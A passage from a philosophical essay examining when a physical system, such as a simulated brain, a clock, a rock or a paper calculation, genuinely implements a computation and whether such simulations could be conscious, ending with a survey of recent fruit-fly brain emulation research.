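But Chalmers also found, as Stoica reports, that a slightly better clock passes the test. The clock needs a feature that stays fixed during a run but can differ between runs, such as the setting of a dial. Suppose our clock has a dial with eight settings, one for each state in which the cells can start. With the dial at s, we label tick t with Fᵗ(s), the state the cells reach t steps after s. If the sample starts at 0, we set the dial to (0, 0, 0), and no label indicates carbon. With the dial, the labels are correct for every starting state.

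The clock still has no detector. Suppose the dial is at (1, 0, 0) and the clock is at tick 1, so the label is (1, 1, 0). To switch off only the detector, we need the label (1, 0, 0), which means winding the clock back one tick. To change only the sample, we need the label (0, 1, 0), which means winding the clock back and turning the dial. In the machine with three wires, each change affects one wire.

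Chalmers therefore adds that a computation's states have components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another as the components do. This requirement excludes the clock with the dial, and it is close to what most people mean when they say that a computer, unlike a rock, really runs a program.

Even this may be too weak if "part" can mean anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted. Such a mapping can count elaborate mathematical mixtures of the network's real components as "parts", chosen so that they affect one another as the algorithm requires.

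### Limiting the work that the encoding does

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that, with a suitable mapping, you could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the output of any program. But the picture would come from the mapping, and the rock would contribute almost nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The conscious tape* compares the rock to a one-time pad, a string of random digits used to encrypt a message. To write a table that turns the rock's states into someone's thoughts, you would already need to know the thoughts.

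Aaronson's test measures how much an object such as a rock contributes to the computation it is said to perform. Someone might offer a waterfall as a chess computer, along with a way to translate its splashes into moves. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults the waterfall could play equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the translation is computing the moves, whereas a real chess computer would save the program that computation.

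This test gives an objective difference between a computer and a waterfall, but it measures how useful a system is to someone outside it. A critic can ask why an experience inside a system should depend on how easily outsiders can read it. The best answer is that the test shows where the structure is. If the translation from waterfall to chess game has to supply all of the game's organisation, the waterfall doesn't have that organisation.

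The limit should depend on whether a short enough translation exists, not on whether anyone has it. Programmers can process encrypted data without decrypting it, so someone could run the perfect simulation in encrypted form and then delete the only key, which might be stored in another building. Nobody could read the simulation any more, but it would be very strange if deleting the key stopped the simulated person's toothache. It is still unclear how short the translation must be, and it is hard to believe that pain begins at some exact length.

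### Intrinsic realisation

Kanai and Ma want a condition that doesn't mention outside observers. In their definition, a physical system intrinsically realises a computational structure if it implements that structure and the groups of physical states that count as single computational states reflect real distinctions in the system. Those distinctions must affect what the system does and how it responds to intervention.

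They give five conditions for dividing a system into states of its own. Physical causes inside the system must produce the transitions between states. Tampering must change those transitions systematically. The structure must stay the same if we rename the variables. States must differ in what they do, whatever anyone takes them to mean. The present state, together with any input and any tampering, must determine the next state.

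Let B be the original, including as much of the body and surroundings as matters, and let M be the host machine. Write Δ(s, a, ω) for the state that follows s when someone makes the intervention a and the system receives the input ω. M realises B's organisation if there is a one-to-one matching h between their own states, with similar matchings for inputs, interventions and measurements, such that

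h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), a′, ω′),

where a′ and ω′ are the machine's counterparts of a and ω. This is the isomorphism equation with inputs and tampering written in. Any measurement of B's inner workings must also match the corresponding measurement of M's.

Now let K(P) be the organisation that a system P has in its own right, and let Q(P) be some fact about its consciousness, such as whether it is in pain. Kanai and Ma's theorem assumes that Q depends only on K, so that Q(P) = F(K(P)), and that F gives the same result for any two isomorphic organisations. If M realises B, then K(M) and K(B) are isomorphic, and so

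Q(M) = F(K(M)) = F(K(B)) = Q(B).

If pain depends only on a system's own causal organisation, and the host machine has the same organisation as the original, then the machine is in pain whenever the original is.

Kanai and Ma don't claim that pain depends only on this organisation, or that any existing computer is organised like a brain. The theorem doesn't explain why organisation should feel like anything. It would hold whether pain is a kind of organisation or, as Chalmers thinks, is connected to organisation by a law of nature. It also doesn't imply that someone who uploads their brain survives as the same person.

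The clock with the dial fails because we supply its labels. But the account doesn't settle which of a system's real divisions matters for consciousness. A brain has states of its own at the levels of molecules, neurons and whole regions, and Kanai and Ma leave the choice among these levels open.

### A program on an ordinary computer

A program running on silicon with a digital clock could meet these conditions, at least in a simple case. Kanai and Ma say that a machine realises their two-variable system if it holds each variable in a register, and that the registers can be memory cells controlled by a clock. Changing the number in one register changes what happens next as the original rule requires.

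For a person simulated on an ordinary computer, they say only that the answer depends on how the hardware and the simulated system are organised. Two features of such a computer make the question hard to answer.

The stored program raises one difficulty. An engineer can flip a bit in the instructions as easily as a bit that stands for a neuron, but changing the instructions can rewrite the simulated laws of physics, and no change to the original's brain corresponds to that. If changing the program counts as an admissible intervention, the interventions don't match one-to-one and the computer fails the test. Kanai and Ma say that admissible interventions must belong to the system's own physical organisation. That doesn't clearly exclude changes to the program, which is as physical as the data. A functionalist who wants to exclude them needs a reason that doesn't depend on the programmer's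 intentions.

The other is that programs move data around. Kanai and Ma distinguish a circuit in which one register holds a variable throughout from an unfolded circuit, in which a new part holds each successive value and no part holds the variable for the whole run. A program that writes each new value to a fresh place in memory resembles the unfolded circuit, although moving a number seems unlikely to stop a mind from feeling pain. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component matters to consciousness.

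*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* applies similar conditions to a standard chatbot. The chatbot's internal activity is brief, and little besides a stored transcript carries over from one exchange to the next, so its variables don't sustain one another from session to session the way a simulated brain's would.

### Recordings, tables and paper

*The conscious tape* argues that if consciousness is the output of a computation, that output could be written on a tape, and the tape would be conscious even while lying in a drawer. If consciousness is instead the process of computing, two programs with identical outputs could differ in consciousness, and the post questions whether a computationalist can accept this. One reader was willing to call a tape conscious if it recorded every step of the computation as well as the result. Another replied that a history of consciousness isn't consciousness,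 but that a machine replaying the tape would bring the consciousness back.

On Chalmers's account and on Kanai and Ma's, neither the tape nor the replay is conscious, because changing one frame doesn't change the next. A replay counts as conscious only if consciousness depends only on which states occur and in what order. Anyone who accepts that view has very little basis for denying that the labelled clock is conscious too.

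Bishop answers the demand for counterfactuals with the example of a robot running a supposedly conscious program. Suppose we work out in advance every instruction it will carry out today and delete the rest. The robot does exactly what it would have done anyway, so it is hard to believe that deleting unused code removed its experience. Conscious Entities' *dancing pixies* (2009) replies that this repair undermines the rest of Bishop's case. Even a pruned program has causal connections between its states, which a rock's arbitrary list of states lacks. So the pruned robot may well be conscious, but this gives no reason to think that the rock is.

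A complete lookup table responds correctly when the inputs change, so it counts as conscious if only inputs and outputs matter. Kanai and Ma's earlier theory, Canonical Functionalism, treated such a table as equivalent to the system it copied. They now regard that theory as incomplete because it ignored the inner workings. Their new account excludes the table unless its entries are physically organised to affect one another as the original's parts do, in which case it is no longer just a table.

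Calculating a person on paper is the hardest of these cases for a functionalist to dismiss. A clerk with enough pencils and time could work through the same equations as the host machine. If the clerk changed a digit representing one neuron, the later digits would change as they should. By Chalmers's standard, the calculation is conscious if the clerk follows the rules reliably, much as he accepts the case of the single worker with a pile of notes. One reader of *The conscious tape* agrees, but adds that anyone watching the clerk write would be looking at the wrong level to see the consciousness.

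Unlike a circuit, in which a voltage forces the next gate to switch, the clerk may get bored and stop. But this affects only how long the calculation lasts, since each digit still depends on the earlier ones for as long as the clerk keeps working.

Under Kanai and Ma's conditions, it could matter how the clerk records each step. If the clerk erases each old value and writes the new one in the same box, the box is a lasting component, like a register. If the clerk starts a new sheet for every step, the calculation is like the unfolded circuit. So, on a theory that requires lasting components, whether the person on paper feels anything could depend on whether the clerk reuses the same boxes. This strange consequence counts against such theories, unless their defenders can explain why a variable must stay in one place.

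### Maudlin's machine with idle parts

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), argues that consciousness can't depend on what a system would have done in different circumstances. He starts from the supervenience thesis, that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences, if any, during it. In support, he notes that stimulating an area of the brain immediately produces an experience.

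His argument can be applied to the three wires. Suppose a rotating drum, like the one in a music box, sets the wires to (5, 0, 0), then (5, 5, 0), then (5, 5, 5). A checker compares the wires with the drum's schedule at each step. If they differ, it stops the drum and switches on the ordinary circuitry to take over. The whole machine now responds correctly to any tampering, so it seems to implement the rule. If we unplug the ordinary circuitry, the machine can no longer respond this way, so it no longer seems to implement the rule.

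In an undisturbed run, however, the ordinary circuitry never does anything, so the machine's activity is the same whether or not that circuitry is plugged in. If the same kind of machine were built for a person's brain, then according to the supervenience thesis, plugging in the circuitry couldn't affect whether there is any pain. But it would affect which computation the machine implements. Maudlin concludes that running the computation can't be what makes the machine conscious.

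*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) rejects the idea that only activity matters. It also points out that a machine with its backup unplugged still implements some computation if it checks its state at each step and behaves differently when the state is wrong. Each step then depends on the one before, unlike the frames of a replayed film. This smaller computation may be enough for consciousness, so unplugging the backup needn't remove it. But if a film of a brain isn't conscious, it is hard to see why adding a device that stops the projector at a damaged frame would make it conscious.

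Kanai and Ma avoid the problem differently, by requiring the components that carry the unused possibilities to be active in producing the present state. A register meets this requirement because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step of the actual run. The backup circuitry does not, so the drum machine doesn't realise the computation whether or not the backup is plugged in.

This solution is neat, but it is unclear whether it follows from their definition. They say idle machinery fails the conditions about tampering and renaming, but with the backup plugged in, tampering does change the run systematically. Requiring a part to be active looks like an extra condition, and they would have to explain how it applies to a neuron that happens to be silent during a toothache.

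If the condition is right, it favours simulations of physics over other programs. Many programs contain instructions for special cases that never arise, and those instructions are as idle as the backup. A physics simulation applies the same few rules to every particle at every step, so the instructions that would respond if a neuron fired differently are already running.

### Many computations in one machine

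Stoica argues that an ordinary computer is as ambiguous as the clock. His first example is a device with two switches and a pointer, which counts as any of eight logic gates depending on which positions we label "true". His main theorem concerns a program that keeps its input in memory while a clock counts upwards. Runs from different inputs never merge or repeat, so we can swap the labels on any two complete runs without changing which state follows which. We can therefore read the final state for one input as the final state for any other. Since the relabelling covers every possible input, it also meets the demand for counterfactuals.

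He demonstrates this with a program that tries to divide some coins fairly between two friends. There are three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin. The program checks only the division in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. To read off the result of giving the other friend the 25 and one of the 5s, we apply a formula that subtracts twice the value of the coins that move:

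60 − 2 × (25 + 5) = 0.

That division is fair, and Stoica says the computer had already checked it in encrypted form. But the formula did the sum, and Stoica acknowledges that applying it amounts to undoing the first calculation and doing another. He also admits that recovering the results for all the divisions takes time that doubles with each extra coin, as checking them one by one does. By Aaronson's standard, the decoding performed the other computations.

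The three wires are a more troublesome example. If we swap the labels so that 0 volts means 1 and 5 volts means 0, the normal run reads (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0), which is a false alarm dying away in a world without carbon. The encoding does almost none of the computation, each wire still corresponds to one cell, and the rule holds from all eight states. So none of the repairs determines whether the machine is correctly indicating carbon or recovering from a mistake.

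A functionalist can answer that these are two names for one structure. In the cell world, 0 and 1 play symmetrical roles, so nothing in its organisation distinguishes carbon from its absence. Pain and pleasure aren't symmetrical in a brain. Pain makes you pull your hand away, pleasure makes you reach for more, and they affect memory and attention differently, so we couldn't swap them throughout and keep the same organisation. This answer works if every difference in experience comes with a difference in structure, which functionalists already believe.

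Stoica also argues that if human minds were computations, your brain would be running all the alternative minds as well, and nearly all of them would be incoherent. Let H be the claim that minds are computations, and C the fact that your own mind is reasonably coherent. Stoica holds that P(C | H) is almost zero and P(C | not H) is 1, so by Bayes' theorem your coherence is overwhelming evidence against H. This assumes that every relabelling produces a mind and that you were equally likely to be any of them. A functionalist who limits which encodings count rejects the first assumption, so the calculation doesn't apply. Stoica also notes that a simulation of a coherent person could reason the same way and conclude, wrongly by his account, that it wasn't a computation.

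He replies that limits on encodings depart from computer science's notion of computation. A universal computer can simulate machines whose parts are arranged quite differently from its own, so computer science can't require the parts to match. He is right about computer science. The functionalist can accept this and say that consciousness requires a particular way of computing, but then can no longer say that any computer running the right program would be conscious.

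### Whether computation belongs to our description

McLean argues in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* that experience is an objective matter but computation isn't. On this view, which computation a process carries out is fuzzy and is part of our map of the process, not the process itself, so experience can't be computation. Lerchner reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that computation needs a mapmaker.

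McLean illustrates the point with an alien who has perfect instruments and unlimited time, and who finds the processors simulating your brain. The alien doesn't know our file formats or how we store numbers. It might study the heat of the chips instead of the charges in the transistors, or decide that the machine was simulating colliding galaxies. McLean doubts that it could discover whose experience the processors were supposed to be producing.

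The encrypted simulation showed that the alien's difficulty doesn't mean there is nothing to discover. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* also distinguishes calling a voltage "1", a convention that no experiment could show to be wrong, from predicting that this voltage opens that gate, which the alien can test by changing the voltage. Similarly, *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) contrasts a thrown rock, which would follow its path whatever symbols we attached to it, with a billiard-ball computer, in which someone has arranged the balls' paths so that their collisions carry out logical operations.

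So McLean's claim is too strong, but part of it still holds. Before testing anything, the alien must choose where the system ends and which quantities to measure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* acknowledges that it has no principle for making this choice from the system alone. Experiments can eliminate bad choices and still leave several good ones; for example, a heart is both a pump and an electrical oscillator.

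This is not a problem for hearts, but McLean wants there to be one right answer about what you are experiencing. A functionalist could say that a machine with several real organisations has several experiences, none aware of the others. That is consistent, and Kanai and Ma allow for it. But nobody has evidence of extra experiences in a human head, and a theory that requires them is less attractive than one that picks out a single organisation.

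### Treating every consistent world as real

A few people accept that no machine needs to run the computation. Under *The conscious tape*, one reader describes a view on which a program that would write a philosophical paper about consciousness is conscious even if nobody runs it or builds a machine to run it on. On this view, to be conscious is to have a place in a consistent mathematical structure, and all such structures are equally real. The rock is no longer a problem, because the minds we read into it exist anyway and the rock doesn't create them.

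Another reader defends the Pythagorean idea that our world is a mathematical object, arguing that physics keeps confirming it. When asked which observation could distinguish this from the more modest claim that the world consists largely of things that obey mathematical laws, the reader admits there is none, but replies that the bolder claim gains support each time something turns out to be mathematical, because it has no exceptions. Even if that is right, it supports only the claim that our world is mathematical and gives no reason to believe that all other mathematical worlds exist.

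The view also makes our expectations hard to justify. Many consistent worlds match ours until this moment and then fall into disorder. If these worlds are as real as ours, someone who holds the view has to explain why we should expect the floor to be there tomorrow.

A third reader wondered what we would owe to a switched-off machine containing a person. The machine's first state and the number N determine its state after N steps, so perhaps we could run it by counting aloud. And if the person exists as a mathematical object whether or not the machine runs, there seems to be nothing wrong with smashing the machine. Someone replied that, by the same reasoning, a doctor could treat a patient in a coma with a stopwatch.

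Someone who accepts this view can agree that the simulated person is conscious, but not that the host machine has anything to do with it. Switching the machine on or off would not start or stop any experience, such as a toothache.

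## Whether physics can be simulated perfectly and what a rough simulation would show

The argument from perfect simulation assumes that a computer could simulate the physics of a brain exactly. A digital computer could do this only if the laws of physics are computable, meaning that a fixed procedure can work out what happens next, to any accuracy, in a finite number of steps. The simulation must also need only a finite number of digits, because no memory can hold infinitely many.

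Aaronson accepts the first condition, which he calls the Physical Church-Turing Thesis. It states that a Turing machine, perhaps with a supply of random numbers, can simulate our laws of physics to any desired precision. He sees no compelling reason to believe in physical processes that solve uncomputable problems. The thesis is a claim about our universe, so mathematics alone can't prove it.

### Running out of digits

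Simulating physics to "any desired precision" is a weaker standard than simulating it "without error". Suppose a world consists of one number between 0 and 1, and at each step its law doubles the number and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes the first digit after the point. A computer that stores 50 digits of the starting number has none left after 50 steps. To get the first 10 digits right after n steps, it has to start with n + 10 digits. Any run that ends therefore needs only a finite number of digits, but no fixed number is enough for every run.

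If small differences grow in a similar way in a brain, a longer simulation needs more digits, which takes more computation but is not impossible. Continuous quantities would be a more serious problem for the isomorphism equation. If positions and voltages vary continuously, the world has infinitely many possible states but the machine's memory has only finitely many, so no encoding can match them one for one, and the equation could hold only up to some error.

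Functionalists can accept an imperfect simulation if its errors are smaller than the disturbances a brain already tolerates. Molecules in warm tissue jostle constantly, and it is hard to believe that a toothache depends on the fortieth digit of one ion's position. But functionalists would then be claiming only that the simulation is accurate in every respect that matters to experience, and they would have to say which respects those are.

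### Penrose's non-computable physics

Penrose rejects the first condition. He thinks consciousness involves physics that no algorithm can reproduce. One of his arguments uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a computer working within a fixed, consistent set of axioms, rich enough for arithmetic, can't prove that those axioms are consistent. Penrose argues that we can see from outside the system that they are, so our understanding can't be an algorithm. He expects the missing physics to come from a theory in which gravity changes quantum mechanics, and he thinks microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, are sensitive to it.

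Aaronson replies that he can't simply see which systems are consistent. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are, but he has no idea about set theory with certain enormous infinities added. He relies on trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from using the same fallible method. Alan Turing had given much the same answer in his paper on the Turing test.

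In his 2016 discussion with Aaronson, Penrose argued from evolution instead. He said an algorithm for producing mathematical truths wouldn't have helped our ancestors escape sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given us a general capacity for understanding, which he says is not algorithmic. Aaronson answered that claims about what couldn't have evolved have a poor track record in biology. Penrose's argument also doesn't show that a general capacity for understanding can't be an algorithm.

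Experimenters can test whether gravity makes quantum states collapse as Penrose predicts, and Aaronson hopes they will do so soon. He will keep trusting ordinary quantum mechanics until someone detects a deviation from it. Even a positive result might not help Penrose, since the collapse could follow a rule that a computer with random numbers can simulate.

Aaronson admires Penrose for proposing a physical property that would set brains apart from existing computers. But Penrose's proposal, even if correct, doesn't support dfranke's view that a perfect simulation would match a person's behavior without feeling anything human. If non-computable events in the brain affect what people say, a digital computer will eventually get some of their words wrong, so it can't simulate them perfectly. A functionalist could then propose a machine that uses the same exotic physics.

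### Impossible and unaffordable

Ordinary quantum mechanics raises a problem of cost instead. A two-level particle is one that a measurement can find in either of two states, such as spin up or spin down. Describing one takes two numbers, and describing two together takes four, one for each combination. In general, n particles take 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 of them take

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that stored one number on every atom would run out of room long before it reached a brain. Yet the calculation is still computable, because a Turing machine has as much tape and time as it needs.

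That figure is for a general quantum state, in which any particle may be entangled with any other. If the 300 particles were independent, 600 numbers would be enough. Real matter is often simpler than the general case, and approximate methods take advantage of this. McLean, in *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, considers methods in which the computation required grows with the cube of the number of atoms, and estimates that simulating a brain would still take 10⁷⁵ operations per step. On a quantum computer, the computation required might grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. McLean thinks such a simulation could be possible in principle on Earth, though engineering problems might rule it out.

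The argument from perfect simulation doesn't assume that a perfect simulation is practical, so the amount of computation needed doesn't refute it. But because so much is needed, the first simulated person anyone has to make a decision about will probably be a rough copy.

### One brain's exact future or a possible one

How much a simulation has to get right also depends on whether it must follow one particular person. Aaronson imagines someone who tells you to go and write a paper, then opens an envelope and shows you the exact paper you wrote. If quantum events make your choices partly random, the best anyone could offer might be a program that draws papers from the same probability distribution as you do. The isomorphism equation then becomes an equation about probabilities. If P(s′ | s) is the chance that the world goes from state s to state s′, and P_M is the corresponding chance for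 the machine, the requirement is

P_M(E(s′) | E(s)) = P(s′ | s).

The simulated person might stub a toe on a day when the original doesn't, and after a month the two might disagree about politics. The simulation therefore wouldn't reliably predict what the original was going to do. Aaronson thinks exact prediction also bears on free will and personal identity.

It is hard to see why small errors in a simulation should matter to whether the simulated person feels pain. If the room had been slightly warmer this morning, a few of your synapses would have behaved differently, and by evening you might have been thinking about something else, but you would have been just as conscious. The argument that a simulated person's reports are true also still holds, because we can compare the causes of their words with those of a person who could have existed.

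### Theoretical and practical functionalism

Leaving detail out of a simulation is a bigger change than letting random events turn out differently. It takes us from McLean's theoretical version of functionalism, which concerns a simulation of every atom, to the practical version, which concerns a coarser model that a classical computer on Earth could run in real time.

McLean cares more about the practical claim because most of the decisions people face depend on it. Anyone who uploads a mind, or any civilisation that simulates its ancestors to study their culture, will probably leave out atomic detail. Bostrom's premise is close to the practical claim, since it needs detail only down to the synapses. McLean says Chalmers's fading qualia argument needs the practical claim too, because a chip that simulated every molecule of a neuron wouldn't fit in a skull. Putting the computer in a giant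 structure around the sun wouldn't help, since signals would take minutes to get there and back.

In *Is the mind a program?*, McLean gives three conditions for a coarse model. It must be simple enough to run. It must be causally closed, so that it can predict its own next state without the details it leaves out. And it must contain everything that determines the experience. Let A(s) be the coarse description of the full state s. The model is causally closed if there is a rule G such that, for every s,

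A(F(s)) = G(A(s)).

In the world of three cells, a model can meet the second condition and still leave out something important. If we drop the reporter, the next values of the sample and the detector both depend only on the sample, so the model is causally closed. But we can't learn from it whether anything has announced carbon.

If we drop the detector instead, the model isn't causally closed. The states (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) now look the same, because each has a 1 in the sample and a 0 in the reporter. One step later, the reporter holds 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no rule that ignores the detector can predict both.

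### Whether the brain has software

McLean doubts that any model of the brain meets all three conditions and, like Seth, thinks that brains don't separate software from hardware. A brain runs only one mind, so there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the two, and separating them uses more energy. According to McLean, neuromorphic computers, in which software and hardware are more closely entangled, can be 10,000 times as efficient as ordinary processors. Evolution also adds new features by changing what is already there, as a hurried programmer does with code, until everything depends on everything else.

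Neuroscience gives some support to this. A model that includes only which neurons fire and when leaves out ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, which also affects firing. ATP carries signals between astrocytes, cells that can influence neurons. It breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to make us sleepy. Inside neurons, it helps produce another messenger that can change their responses in less than a second. If you add ATP to the model, you may also need the heat, ion channels and electromagnetic fields that affect how it spreads. McLean expects each addition to require more until the model is too complex to run.

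The same chemistry adds to Seth's doubts about Chalmers's chips. In *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean points out that a chip would also need a supply of chemicals for making new neurotransmitters, and the designer might find that only a real neuron can perform all the necessary functions.

One reader of *Is the mind a program?* objected that even a laptop isn't causally closed, since a wiring fault can affect what it does, and McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, and asked for evidence that a neglected mechanism plays a major role in the brain's computation. McLean replied that the case for each mechanism is weak, but there are many of them. If there were 20, each with an independent 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one mattered would be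 about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A third reader answered that McLean also has to show that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation to simulate. This reader expected a model that is feasible to run to differ from them no more than they differ from their usual self when very short of sleep, and thought it would be conscious.

That seems the best reply. Adenosine affects how you feel late at night, but you can be exhausted and still feel a toothache. McLean gives good reasons to think that a coarse model's experience wouldn't be exactly the same as the original's, but not that it would have no experience. McLean accepts that the weaker claims are less vulnerable, but argues that if the experience differs, the program can't fully explain it. A functionalist can answer that the coarse model runs a slightly different program, so it should have a slightly different experience.

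### What a rough model gets wrong

Missing detail does more damage to the argument that a simulated person's reports are true. For example, a programmer could drop the detector from the cell world and give the reporter the sample's previous value instead.

| Step | Cell world (S, D, R) | Rough model (S, R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |

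The reporter signals carbon after two steps in the cell world but after one in the rough model, so an inside query at step 1 gets a wrong answer. From step 2 onwards, the model matches the cell world on the sample and the reporter. But the model has no detector, so nobody can set off a false alarm by tampering with one.

A simulation made only of neurons contains no atoms. Nothing in it plays the role of carbon, so "I am made of carbon" is no longer true, even in the sense the simulated person means it. If they point a spectrometer at a piece of their own brain, the screen shows whatever the programmers arranged for it to show. A functionalist can still defend the person's claim about pain, but no longer as one of many things the person gets right about their world.

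That defence is also weaker for a rough simulation, because the causes of the reports match only as far as the model includes them. If the model leaves out chemicals that make pain better or worse, the simulated person might groan when the real person would, but partly from different causes. Opponents can now find many inside queries with different answers, which they couldn't do with a perfect simulation. Functionalists can say that most of these differences don't matter to pain, but they need a theory of pain to say which ones do.

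It also matters how engineers get the model to talk. If they only copy synapses and the rough model says the right things about consciousness, its words are evidence that it works as we do. The same words are much weaker evidence if the engineers adjusted the model until it said them.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense and calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. As of 2025, nobody had simultaneously recorded the individual activity of that share of any animal's neurons. The largest densely reconstructed pieces of mouse and human brain were each about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece. Researchers had run simulations on the scale of a human brain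 only as feasibility tests with simplified biology.

Simulations of fruit flies are much further along. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly using a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and predictions of the neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, leaking charge and firing at a threshold. The researchers had to adjust only one number, the strength per synapse.

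When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one run out of 100. The researchers could test 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right. Excluding one large set of experiments in which usually nothing happened, 84% were right.

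The model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, neurons that don't spike, the shapes of neurons, internal states and long-range chemical signals. It also assumes that no neuron fires at rest. This may explain why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting other neurons. If those neurons are already silent, inhibiting them changes nothing. The model also failed on Usnea, which appears to depend on the kind of chemical signal that the model omits. McLean could cite both failures as evidence that the missing details matter. But the model is crude and still did well enough to support the other side too, at least for feeding and grooming in a fly.

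A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, released in 2026, prompted a wave of videos of fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. Mineault examined the simulations whose code was available and found that most don't connect the senses to movement through the brain's own wiring. The one that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. A connectome, or wiring map, gives the number of synapses but not their exact strengths or delays, which modellers have to guess or fit.

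The company Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model was based on Shiu and colleagues' work and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the connection to the body. Two weeks after Eon announced an "uploaded" fly, other researchers presented a "digital sphinx", which The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes as a network based on a worm's connectome that controls a fly's body. If a worm's wiring can control a fly's body, lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

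A better test is to examine the neurons' activity. 许's (2026) news report for China Science Daily, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, describes a digital fly with 96 leg muscles connected to the neurons that control them. When researchers prompted it to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons also made the digital fly turn.

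Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to check the tracing would add $7–21 billion. Better software has since made the checking much cheaper, but Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

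The argument from perfect simulation doesn't apply to systems that only imitate human speech. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it wasn't there. The argument depends on copying what happens in the brain between the stubbed toe and the complaint, but the language model learns only from the written complaint. It might say "I am in pain" just as the writer would, but the argument gives no reason to believe or disbelieve it.
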